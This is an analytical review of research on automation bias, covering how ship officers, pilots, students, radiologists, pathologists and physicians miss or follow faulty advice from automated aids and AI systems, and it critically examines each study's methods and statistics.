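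On the evening of the accident, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from confirming it by eye, and the target was probably a different buoy that marked a wreck. The second officer took over the watch at 20:00. Shortly after 20:30 the lookouts reported red lights, which were on Nantucket, but he took no action. He did not see the next buoy but told the ship's master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. A few minutes after the master left the bridge at about 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and the second officer again did nothing. The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display".

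The accident began with an omission error, when the officers missed a fault that set off no loud alarm. The same faulty source also put a wrong position on the map. By the end, the second officer was following that position despite contrary evidence from his lookouts, which is a commission error.

The attention account explains only part of this. The sea was calm, visibility was at least 10 miles, and the second officer had two lookouts, so he does not seem to have had the competing tasks that people had in the flight simulations. His situation was closer to the one Bainbridge describes, in which an operator has little to do except monitor. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in a system that worked faultlessly.

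The NTSB cited the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues to explain the crew's poor monitoring. Its probable-cause finding named the officers' over-reliance on automation, inadequate training by the cruise line, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. The design problem was partly one of visibility. Parasuraman and Riley list visibility, along with workload, reliability and consistency, among the influences on how well people monitor automation.

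### Systems that fail once in years

The monitoring aid in the 80-student study failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, and even the single failure in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment came within half an hour. The officers on the Royal Majesty, by contrast, had relied on a GPS that, according to the NTSB, had performed well for three and a half years. The experiments show that people can miss failures an aid does not report, and that workload and steady reliability affect how often they do, but not how likely a professional is to miss a failure after years without one.

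Ships' officers could be more likely than the students in the laboratory to miss a problem the aid does not report, because a long good record gives people more reason to stop looking. The experimenters also told the students that the aid would sometimes be wrong, while an officer may never have seen his equipment fail silently. But officers could also be less likely to miss the problem, because they have training and standing orders, work in successive watches, and have much more to lose than a student earning course credit.

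More sessions of the same kind would not solve this problem. Suppose a navigation system fails silently once every five years on each ship. Researchers would need about 500 ship-years of records to observe 100 failures. To get results in an afternoon, they have to make failures much more common, which changes the expectations they want to study. Accident reports describe failures that crews missed, but a crew that notices a loose cable and repairs it may leave no report, so investigators cannot calculate what share of failures people catch.

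A high miss rate for events the aid does not report also does not establish that the aid makes people less safe. The students without the aid missed 3% of the six test events. If an aid announced 99% of events and its users responded to all of those but missed all the rest, they would miss only 1%. But the remaining failures may be harder to recover from, because the operator has not practised for years and does not know that anything is wrong. On the Royal Majesty, the second officer switched to manual steering when the ship suddenly veered off course, about five minutes before it grounded, and he did not know why it had veered.

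## Acting on wrong advice

Commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, are easier to observe than omission errors because researchers can record the action. They are harder to explain because the person often has the correct information available, sometimes on the same screen, whereas someone who misses an unreported fault was often looking elsewhere.

The three causes that Mosier and Skitka proposed lead to different predictions. If people follow an aid to save effort, they should check it less when checking takes more work, and they should notice an error once they see contrary evidence. If they believe the machine has superior ability, they should follow it despite that evidence, but stop when they learn how often it is wrong. If they share responsibility, their errors should depend on who else is working on the task and who is accountable for the result. The causes can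 also work together, since a person who thinks the aid is nearly always right has less reason to check it.

### Pilots in simulators

Around 1990, accident investigators cited improper checklist use as a factor in several aircraft accidents. One remedy was an electronic checklist that keeps track of skipped items. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, warned that such systems might solve some problems but create others. They reported a flight simulation in which pilots had to decide which of two engines to shut down, with the automated system indicating one and the traditional instruments the other. The automated system was wrong, but 75% of pilots with an electronic checklist followed it and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist.

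The groups were small, so this gap is weaker evidence than it looks. If each group had four pilots, for example, the same percentages would mean three pilots against one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in four.

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a study of 25 pilots of modern automated airliners, who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed without reporting it and sometimes gave a false message. Omission errors reached 55% on some events. When a false warning of an engine fire appeared, every pilot shut the engine down.

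That unanimous response is hard to interpret, because shutting down a healthy engine may be a reasonable precaution. An airliner can fly on its remaining engine, but an ignored engine fire can destroy it. The pilots' memories are more revealing, because 67% later recalled signs confirming the fire, although the simulator had shown none. If these pilots had knowingly acted on a single doubtful message, they would have remembered only that message. They seem to have believed that they had checked, or that the evidence agreed with the warning.

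Both simulations had too few participants to establish how often airline crews make such errors on real flights. But the participants were professionals doing a familiar job, so inexperience cannot explain their errors, whereas it might explain those of the 80 undergraduates in the flight study.

### Advice that recommends an action

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the rear, can both lead to a stall, but they require nearly opposite responses from the pilot. An aid that identifies the wrong location can therefore lead a pilot to respond the wrong way. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder tested this with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a "status" display that identified the location of the ice, and nine had a "command" display that also recommended a response.

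| | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30.00% |
| Correct advice | 18.08% |
| Wrong advice | 88.89% |

The aid prevented about 12 stalls per 100 encounters when its advice was correct and caused about 59 more per 100 when it was wrong. If these rates held however reliable the aid was, it would have to be right about 83% of the time to prevent as many stalls as it caused.

Pilots given wrong advice could feel the aircraft move in ways that contradicted it, but most followed it anyway. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than their stall rate suggests. Pilots without an aid stalled in nearly a third of encounters, so the feel of the aircraft is a poor guide even for someone who relies on nothing else. Pilots also have only seconds to decide, which leaves little time to check the advice. Under these conditions, following a mostly reliable aid may be the best policy available, even though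 it can lead to a stall when the aid is wrong.

Wrong advice did more harm on the command display than on the status display. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reported a similar pattern in 2007 with a simulated military task, in which participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only organised the information, while three others supported the decision to different degrees. All four improved performance when they were right. When the aids were wrong, participants decided less accurately than they did without an aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one best choice.

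People's tendency to save effort would explain this pattern. When an aid only organises information, people still have to work out what to do, and they may notice an error as they do so. They can skip that work if the aid recommends one action, and will then find an error only if they do the work anyway.

The pattern isn't consistent. A later simulation of icing did not reproduce the extra harm from the command display. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids, each doing more of a fault-repair job than the last, and found no significant difference in how many people accepted a wrong diagnosis. It also discusses a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which people checked more when the aid would carry out its own advice unless they vetoed it. But that aid gave everyone a fixed time to veto, so people gained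 nothing by approving quickly.

### Overlooking the evidence or discounting it

A commission error alone does not show whether the person overlooked the contrary evidence or discounted it. Skitka tried to separate these explanations in three studies where participants did not have to look for evidence. They read written scenarios that described the computer's advice, the contradicting gauges and the reliability of each, then said what they would do. If people discount other evidence in favour of a computer, they should still side with it here, but if they normally fail to look, the preference should disappear.

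In the first study, 70 students imagined hearing a loud bang and smelling smoke while flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different combinations of computer reliability and gauge reliability (90%, 80% or 50% each) and distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, almost exactly an even split. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

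The individual scores behind this average clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which correspond to siding with the gauges or with the computer in 12 of the 18 choices. Some people therefore leaned towards the computer even with the reliability figures in front of them, but about as many leaned towards the gauges. Students who scored as more closed-minded on a personality questionnaire sided with the computer slightly more often. That trait did not predict the preference in the other two scenarios, so the result may have been due to chance.

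Skitka also wanted to test a rival explanation of commission errors, that people might follow wrong directives because they prefer acting to waiting when they are unsure, whatever the source of the advice. In her flight simulations, the aid had wrongly directed students to act when the instruments implied that they should do nothing. In the aircraft scenario both sources called for action, so she designed two more scenarios in which only one of them did.

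In the car scenario, 69 students imagined driving home at night. For half of them, the car's computer warned that the engine was overheating and recommended stopping, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer found nothing wrong. The average was again close to zero, at −0.01, but students tended to follow whichever source implied they should stop. They did so mainly in a safe neighbourhood, and sometimes even when the other source was more reliable. In a dangerous neighbourhood, where stopping was also risky, they had no clear preference.

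In the nuclear scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a reactor. A shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of residents, and in some choices, failing to shut down an overheating reactor could also release radioactivity. Overall, students followed the computer in about half of their choices (average 0.04). When only the computer indicated a shutdown, they followed it in about 68% of choices (average 0.36). When only the gauges did, they followed the gauges in about 69% (average −0.38). They therefore shut the reactor down about two times in three, whichever source indicated it. This tendency to shut down was stronger when people outside the plant were at risk.

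Skitka calls this an "action bias" and treats it as a departure from rational choice, because people sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But reliability isn't the only thing that matters. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and detects overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and look normal. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is:

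(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

The gauges are probably right, but a shutdown is still the better choice if a radiation release would be more than about 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary blackout, which it surely would be. The threshold is much higher if overheating is rare. The scenario did not state how often overheating occurs, so students who shut the reactor down may have been cautious rather than biased.

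The preference for action could explain some commission errors in simulators, including the pilots' response to the false fire warning and some of the students' responses to wrong directives. It does not explain the errors with the electronic checklist or the icing aid, because pilots in those studies had to act either way and the aid only influenced which action they took.

Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they cut their search for information short, rather than because they discount what they find. Her evidence for this is indirect. Students showed no preference for the computer when they didn't have to look for information, and she infers from this that people who make these errors fail to look. The scenarios also stated how reliable each source was, so students had no opportunity to overestimate the computer. The studies therefore count against a preference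 for computers as such, but people without reliability figures might still assume that the computer knows better. The students also had no time pressure and faced no consequences.

### What people looked at before they accepted a wrong diagnosis

A log of what people opened before deciding is better evidence of whether they looked. Manzey and colleagues recorded this in AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a remote space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a fault occurs, such as a leaking or stuck-open valve. An alarm then sounds, and the operator has to identify the fault and send the right repair order.

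Operators can diagnose most faults by comparing two to four readings, but each reading stays hidden until they click on it and then appears for ten seconds. Because the software logged each click, the researchers could compare the readings people opened with those they needed to confirm the diagnosis. They used the necessary readings as a normative standard, a model of ideal checking that they credit to Moray and Inagaki. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had first measured complacency this way in 2008.

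The first experiment had 56 engineering students, who trained for one session of four and a half hours and did the experiment in another. They also had two side tasks, logging carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicking on an icon when it appeared. Fourteen students worked without an aid, and the other 42 each had one of three aids. One aid only displayed a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the third also carried out the actions once the student approved. The experimenters warned all 42 that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and told them to check each diagnosis before sending a repair order.

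While the aid was correct, students using it diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly and worked faster than students without it, who diagnosed about 91% correctly. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students using it (43%) accepted it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so it was not especially hard. Even so, across all 19 faults, a student with the aid would make about 0.4 errors on average, compared with about 1.7 for a student without it.

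Surprisingly, the log showed that 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. The students who caught the error had not opened significantly more of the necessary readings, but they had spent longer on each one. They slowed down when the readings conflicted with the aid, while those who accepted the diagnosis kept the same pace as when the aid was right.

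Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the aid that carried out repairs once a student approved them. This time the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the student filled in a questionnaire about what the readings had shown.

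| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Of these, skipped a necessary reading | 7 | 6 |
| Of these, opened every necessary reading | 11 | 5 |

Five students in the second experiment followed the wrong advice even though they had opened all the relevant readings. Four of them could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall the readings they had checked.

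The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it with inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. They also cite a 2007 simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator for their autopilot's current mode but still acted as if the autopilot were in a different mode.

They consider it unlikely that students misread the evidence to fit the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the conflict was unmistakable. Their results make that explanation more plausible than they allow. The wrong diagnosis would have led a student to expect a standard nitrogen flow, and three students reported seeing one. The pilots who remembered signs of a fire that never existed made the same kind of mistake. The expectation may have shaped what the students saw, or filled a gap in their memory when they answered the questionnaire.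 The steady pace in the first experiment suggests that the error occurred while they were looking, but four students are too few to settle the question.

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it. A supervisor who checked only which readings those 16 had opened would have found nothing wrong.

### A warning compared with a failure

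Students in the first AutoCAMS experiment were clearly warned that the aid could be wrong, but 43% of them still accepted its wrong diagnosis. In an earlier study using the same kind of life-support simulation, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey only told some trainees that the aid could fail, while others saw it fail during training. Those who had seen a failure checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. The share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis varied widely even within this simulation, from about 21% in that study to 75% in a companion study.

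The second AutoCAMS experiment tested the effect of experience more directly. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one that ended the session.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
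| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen a failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant. By an exact calculation, a split this uneven would occur about one time in twenty if experience made no difference, so the result needs to be repeated with more people.

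The length of the aid's good record had no significant effect. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made fewer errors than those who had seen 5, although the researchers had expected each correct diagnosis to make people a little more careless. The result does not support the idea that a good record steadily reduces checking, but two hours is short compared with a career.

An early failure also affected trust and checking differently. Students who experienced one rated the aid as much less trustworthy, and their ratings recovered slowly as it went on working. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. Over the whole session, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students with no early failure. Anyone relying on a questionnaire late in the session would have thought the effect of the failure was wearing off, although the students were still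 checking nearly everything.

A failure may work better than a warning because it gives students some idea of how often the aid is wrong. A warning that the aid is "not perfect" could mean one error in ten or one in ten thousand. Under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, a higher chance of error justifies more checking. An early failure also shows students what a conflict looks like on the readings and what happens if they miss one. The alarm stays red after a wrong repair order, and the student has to control the system by hand until the right repair is finished. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the students who saw a failure learned all of this at once.

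### Which causes the evidence favours

The best-supported explanation is that people were saving effort, though not deliberately. They made a smaller share of the necessary checks when a diagnosis took more work to verify. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, students made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which also required them to operate the system and watch the result. Students whose aid carried out repairs for them were the most likely to skip those extra steps. But a decline of about six percentage points is too small to account for an error rate of 43%. People saved most of the effort by making the checks without attending to the readings.

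This also fits the 80-student flight study, where the aid did not make students feel that they were working less hard. People who deliberately skip work to make their job easier would presumably notice the difference, but people whose attention drifts while they continue with the same routine might not.

There is much less evidence that people see the machine as a superior authority. Someone who defers to an authority would see the contradiction and follow the aid anyway. Only one of the 29 AutoCAMS students is known to have done that, although the experimenters asked about it only in the second experiment. The students in the scenario studies had no overall preference for the computer. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.59. But believing, correctly, that the aid is usually right is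 different from believing that it should prevail over a gauge that contradicts it. The first belief probably affects how closely people look, which would explain why seeing a single failure made students check more.

Shared responsibility is the hardest explanation to judge. In Skitka's study, students who believed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, but they may have inferred this belief afterwards from how often they had followed the aid.

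Two experiments tried to manipulate responsibility. In Skitka's follow-up, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with a co-pilot who helped to monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. A second person might catch more errors, but earlier research had found that people in groups of three made more than twice as many mistakes on a monitoring task as people working alone. Pairs and individuals made about the same number of commission errors. This could mean that sharing responsibility doesn't matter, or that people made less effort in pairs and the second person's help made up for it.

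In the 1998 pilot study, making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect either. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, so this doesn't establish that the feeling caused the checking. Nobody in these studies varied whether people faced consequences for a wrong decision that the aid recommended, which is what responsibility usually means at work.

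## Clinicians given wrong advice by computers

A radiologist who doubts a computer's assessment of a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, cannot resolve the doubt by opening a few readings, as a student in the AutoCAMS simulation could. She can look at the image again, but then she is checking the computer against her own opinion, and if they disagree, she cannot tell which is wrong. A biopsy would settle the question, but she has little reason to order one unless she already suspects cancer.

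Radiologists learn about false alarms much sooner than about missed cancers. When a radiologist recalls a healthy woman, further tests correct the mistake, but she learns of a missed cancer only if a mass appears on a later scan or the patient develops symptoms, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out. Students using AutoCAMS who had seen the aid fail checked it more closely afterwards, but a clinician may accept wrong advice many times without learning that it was wrong.

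Clinicians also often form their own view before they see the computer's advice. This gives them something to compare the advice with, which a pilot with seconds to respond to an alarm may not have. The clinicians' initial view also lets researchers count negative consultations.

### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer. A human reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In a British trial, 50 radiologists, radiographers and breast clinicians read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the marks and once without. The marks made no significant difference to how many cancers they found or how many healthy women they recalled.

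The software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it fails. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. The software marked the right area in 10 of these cancers, only other areas in 11, and nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the trial read the cases with the software's output, and nobody told them that it would perform much worse than before.

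The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were just very hard, the researchers showed the same films, without the software, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

| Cases | Number | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, right area marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only wrong areas marked | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
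| No cancer, something marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, nothing marked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for the unmarked cancers. Some were probably invisible on the films, since experienced readers could not see them even when they knew where to look. Excluding six such cases, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so weaker qualifications are unlikely to explain why the CAD group did worse.

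A more serious difficulty is that readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, including healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Such reluctance would probably matter most where the signs are ambiguous, and the unmarked cancers were the hardest to see. It could therefore account for part of the 25-point gap, although the gap was only 9 points for the cancers that the software marked correctly.

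Evidence of commission errors is much weaker. Readers with CAD recalled 8% of the healthy women whose films had marks, while readers without CAD recalled 13%. If readers had accepted the marks uncritically, the rate should have been higher with CAD.

The software's high rate of false marks may explain both results. In earlier evaluations, it placed an average of about two marks on every case, so readers would have learned that most marks were false. But when a tool marks nearly everything, readers could reasonably take a film with no marks as a sign that the woman was healthy. False marks would then make commission errors rarer and omission errors more common.

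This pattern does not hold for all CAD software. *The message matters*, a later paper on cancer detection, cites studies in which wrong prompts led to more false alarms. It also cites evidence that readers miss more cancers when a prompt fails than when they use no software, which agrees with the British result.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways an unmarked film could mislead a reader. She might end her search early and never see the cancer, or she might see an ambiguous shadow and dismiss it as harmless because the software had not marked it. In the second case, she would be using the software to interpret a sign, although its designers intended it only to help her find one. The AutoCAMS logs mostly pointed to inattention. Reinterpretation is more plausible in mammography, because a shadow on a film can be interpreted in more than one way, whereas a nitrogen flow is either normal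 or not.

The readers had little chance to notice how often the software was failing. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire about the new cases. Of those ten, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

The loss in ordinary use would be much smaller than 25 points, because the software would fail less often. If it missed 10% of cancers, as earlier evaluations suggested, and readers lost 25 points on those, they would miss another 2.5% of all cancers, before counting any that the marks helped them find. At the British trial's miss rate of about 27%, the loss would be nearly 7%. The trial found no net loss, so either the marks helped with other cancers or the effect on missed ones was smaller. A later analysis of the same trial, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD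 prompts range of behaviors in readers*, supports the idea of offsetting effects. It found that CAD helped in some cases and did harm in others, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case, so the software can make things worse for some patients even when its average effect is zero.

### How often clinicians give up a right decision

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2011) reviewed 74 studies, mainly to find out how often clinical decision aids introduce new errors. The range of 6% to 11% for negative consultations comes from this review. Rosbach and colleagues identify five studies of this kind in the review, covering several specialties. In most of them, participants chose between separate options, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and few involved images.

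Goddard and colleagues also pooled four studies that compared clinicians given wrong advice with clinicians who had no aid. Wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if unaided clinicians got 20 of every 100 cases wrong, those given wrong advice would get about 25 wrong. The effect is modest compared with the results from cockpit simulators.

Three of the four pooled studies gave participants only one task. Many human-factors researchers had held that automation bias arises only when people do several things at once. Rosbach and colleagues mention another possible cause, the difficulty of verifying the output. A doctor with no other task may still accept a diagnosis because checking it would require a long search through the patient's history.

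In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked participants to prescribe medicines with correct computer alerts, wrong ones or none, and varied the complexity of the task and whether participants were interrupted. Correct alerts cut errors sharply. When the system failed to give a needed alert, omission errors rose by between 24.5% and 33.3%, depending on the version of the task. Participants also made commission errors in 51.7% to 65.8% of cases. Neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias.

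These commission rates are far above 6% to 11%, partly because they measure the share of false alerts that participants acted on, whereas the lower figures count only switches away from a right answer. Acting on a false alert is also the cautious choice. A prescriber who withdraws a safe drug may expect to find a substitute, so she may consider the mistake minor.

How participants checked their prescriptions helps to explain the errors. Fewer of them opened the relevant drug references when the computer support was wrong than when they had no support, and those who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors of both kinds. Unlike the AutoCAMS students, many of these prescribers did not look at the relevant information in the first place.

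### Errors in ordinary practice

Computers also mislead clinicians outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots. The study does not show how many of the same recordings clinicians would have misread without the software.

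One person's misplaced reliance on technology can mislead another. According to the PSQH article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a member of a hospital's pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, as the correct entry in the ordering system when the intended drug was Dilantin, which prevents seizures. A nurse later noticed that the display on the automated dispensing cabinet did not match the handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but she trusted the display.

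The nurse had found the contradiction and then discounted it, which only one AutoCAMS student is known to have done. She may have had a reason, since a handwritten note can be out of date. But if the cabinet took its information from the pharmacy's system, the display only repeated the first mistake. The paper chart on the Royal Majesty had the same weakness. The nurse needed a source that did not depend on the pharmacy's system, such as the doctor who wrote the prescription.

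### Radiologists with different levels of experience

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They told the radiologists that the suggested ratings came from a new AI system, but they had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the system a good record, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine.

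| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. The very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but even they gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the suggestions were wrong. The advantage of having a senior radiologist would therefore be hard to notice while the system was working well.

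The falls of about 37 to 60 percentage points compare ratings made with right suggestions to ratings made with wrong ones, so they include any benefit from right advice as well as the harm from wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would rate 60% of mammograms correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions would add about 20 points and wrong ones would remove about 40. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion.

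The error rate of 12 in 40 is also high. A hospital that measured such a rate would probably not buy the system, and radiologists who could see the errors would soon distrust it. The radiologists in the experiment got no feedback, so they could detect the errors only by trusting their own reading over that of a product they believed to be good. In clinical work, a better system would mislead radiologists less often, but they might also check it less.

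Experience had a similar effect in another mammography experiment with manipulated AI output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that junior readers made biased decisions in 41.7% of the manipulated cases before the researchers added explanations of the output. Senior readers were less susceptible, but the manipulated output misled them in about one case in six even with explanations.

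### Tumour estimates and the pull of a number

Readers in these mammography experiments chose a category or decided whether to recall a patient, whereas the pathology experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. A numerical estimate makes it possible to separate automation bias from anchoring. Laboratories use these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may run a test that cannot detect the mutation, and the patient may receive the wrong treatment.

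The AI system was real and made its own mistakes. The researchers had trained it on breast cancer images from one collection and used it on images from three collections, including some of bowel cancer. About half of its outputs were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. Of the 28 experts, 25 were pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years of experience.

The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if the expert changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing the AI system's figure. They used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one form of DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the true value. If the true value was 30%, an expert who first said 35% was correct. If the AI system estimated 15% and she then changed her answer to 24%, the case counted as automation bias. If she changed it to 28%, she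 had moved just over a third of the way to the AI system's figure but stayed on the correct side, so the case counted only towards anchoring.

The experts made 560 estimates with the AI system. In 67 of them, they crossed the threshold to agree with it against their first answer. They moved from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. Those 38 changes were 7% of all the estimates, which is the rate of negative consultation.

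Yet the AI system made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Working alone, they missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without a time limit and 15.3 points with one. With the system, they missed by an average of 11.7 and 12.2 points. Both results are possible because many estimates can move closer to the truth without crossing the threshold while a few move to the wrong side of it. Which result matters more depends on how the laboratory uses the number. A laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample passes 25% gains nothing when an estimate improves from 60% to 65%.

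To create time pressure, the researchers gave the experts a 10-second countdown for half of the images. Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280. The wrong answers in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers interpret this as more severe automation bias, although they present it only as a description of the sample. With 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered errors, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap of 8 points could easily have arisen by chance.

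The evidence that time pressure increased anchoring is stronger. In the statistical model, the weight on the AI system's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of how far experts moved towards the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

This increase may have been sensible, because the experts made larger errors when they had only 10 seconds, whereas the AI system's estimates did not change. If the experts and the system were equally accurate without a time limit, the best weight on the system, by the rule for combining two independent estimates, would be 0.50. If the experts' typical error grew in proportion to their average error, which rose from 13.6 to 15.3, the best weight would rise to about 0.56, which is almost the same size as the observed change.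 The experts and the system may not have been equally accurate without a time limit, but the calculation shows that greater reliance under time pressure is not by itself evidence of bias.

The experts also shifted towards advice that was worse than their own first estimate, but less than they did towards better advice, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They would have had to know the true value to ignore all the bad advice.

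Other studies of time pressure have had conflicting results. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a review, reports that automation bias is particularly marked under time pressure and in ambiguous or rare cases. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. They also point out that pathologists usually face a long queue of specimens, not a countdown on each one. Unlike the experts in their study, a pathologist with a queue can choose which cases to hurry.

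More experienced pathologists relied on the AI system less. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by an estimated 0.06 for each step up in experience, so a pathologist with more than 15 years would score about 0.18 lower than one with fewer than 5. Only two participants had fewer than 5 years of experience.

Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the system slightly less, but those who were more confident in their aided estimates relied on it more. The researchers suggest that people who feel reassured by the system may align their decisions with it. Adopting the system's estimate could also make people more confident, because they then have a second opinion that agrees with theirs.

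A study by Ong and colleagues suggests that feeling reassured by an AI system is an unreliable sign that a decision is right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes how clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. They felt more confident and found the work less demanding with the system, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A clinician who is unsure might ask a colleague or order a test, so false confidence can remove a chance to catch the error.

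### Physicians with access to ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects physicians from a chatbot's mistakes. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes.

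The researchers assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups. The control group could see unmodified diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The treatment group could see the same kind of recommendations, but with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. Both groups could consult or ignore the recommendations and could use other diagnostic resources. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the recommended next steps.

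| Outcome | Control group | Treatment group | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

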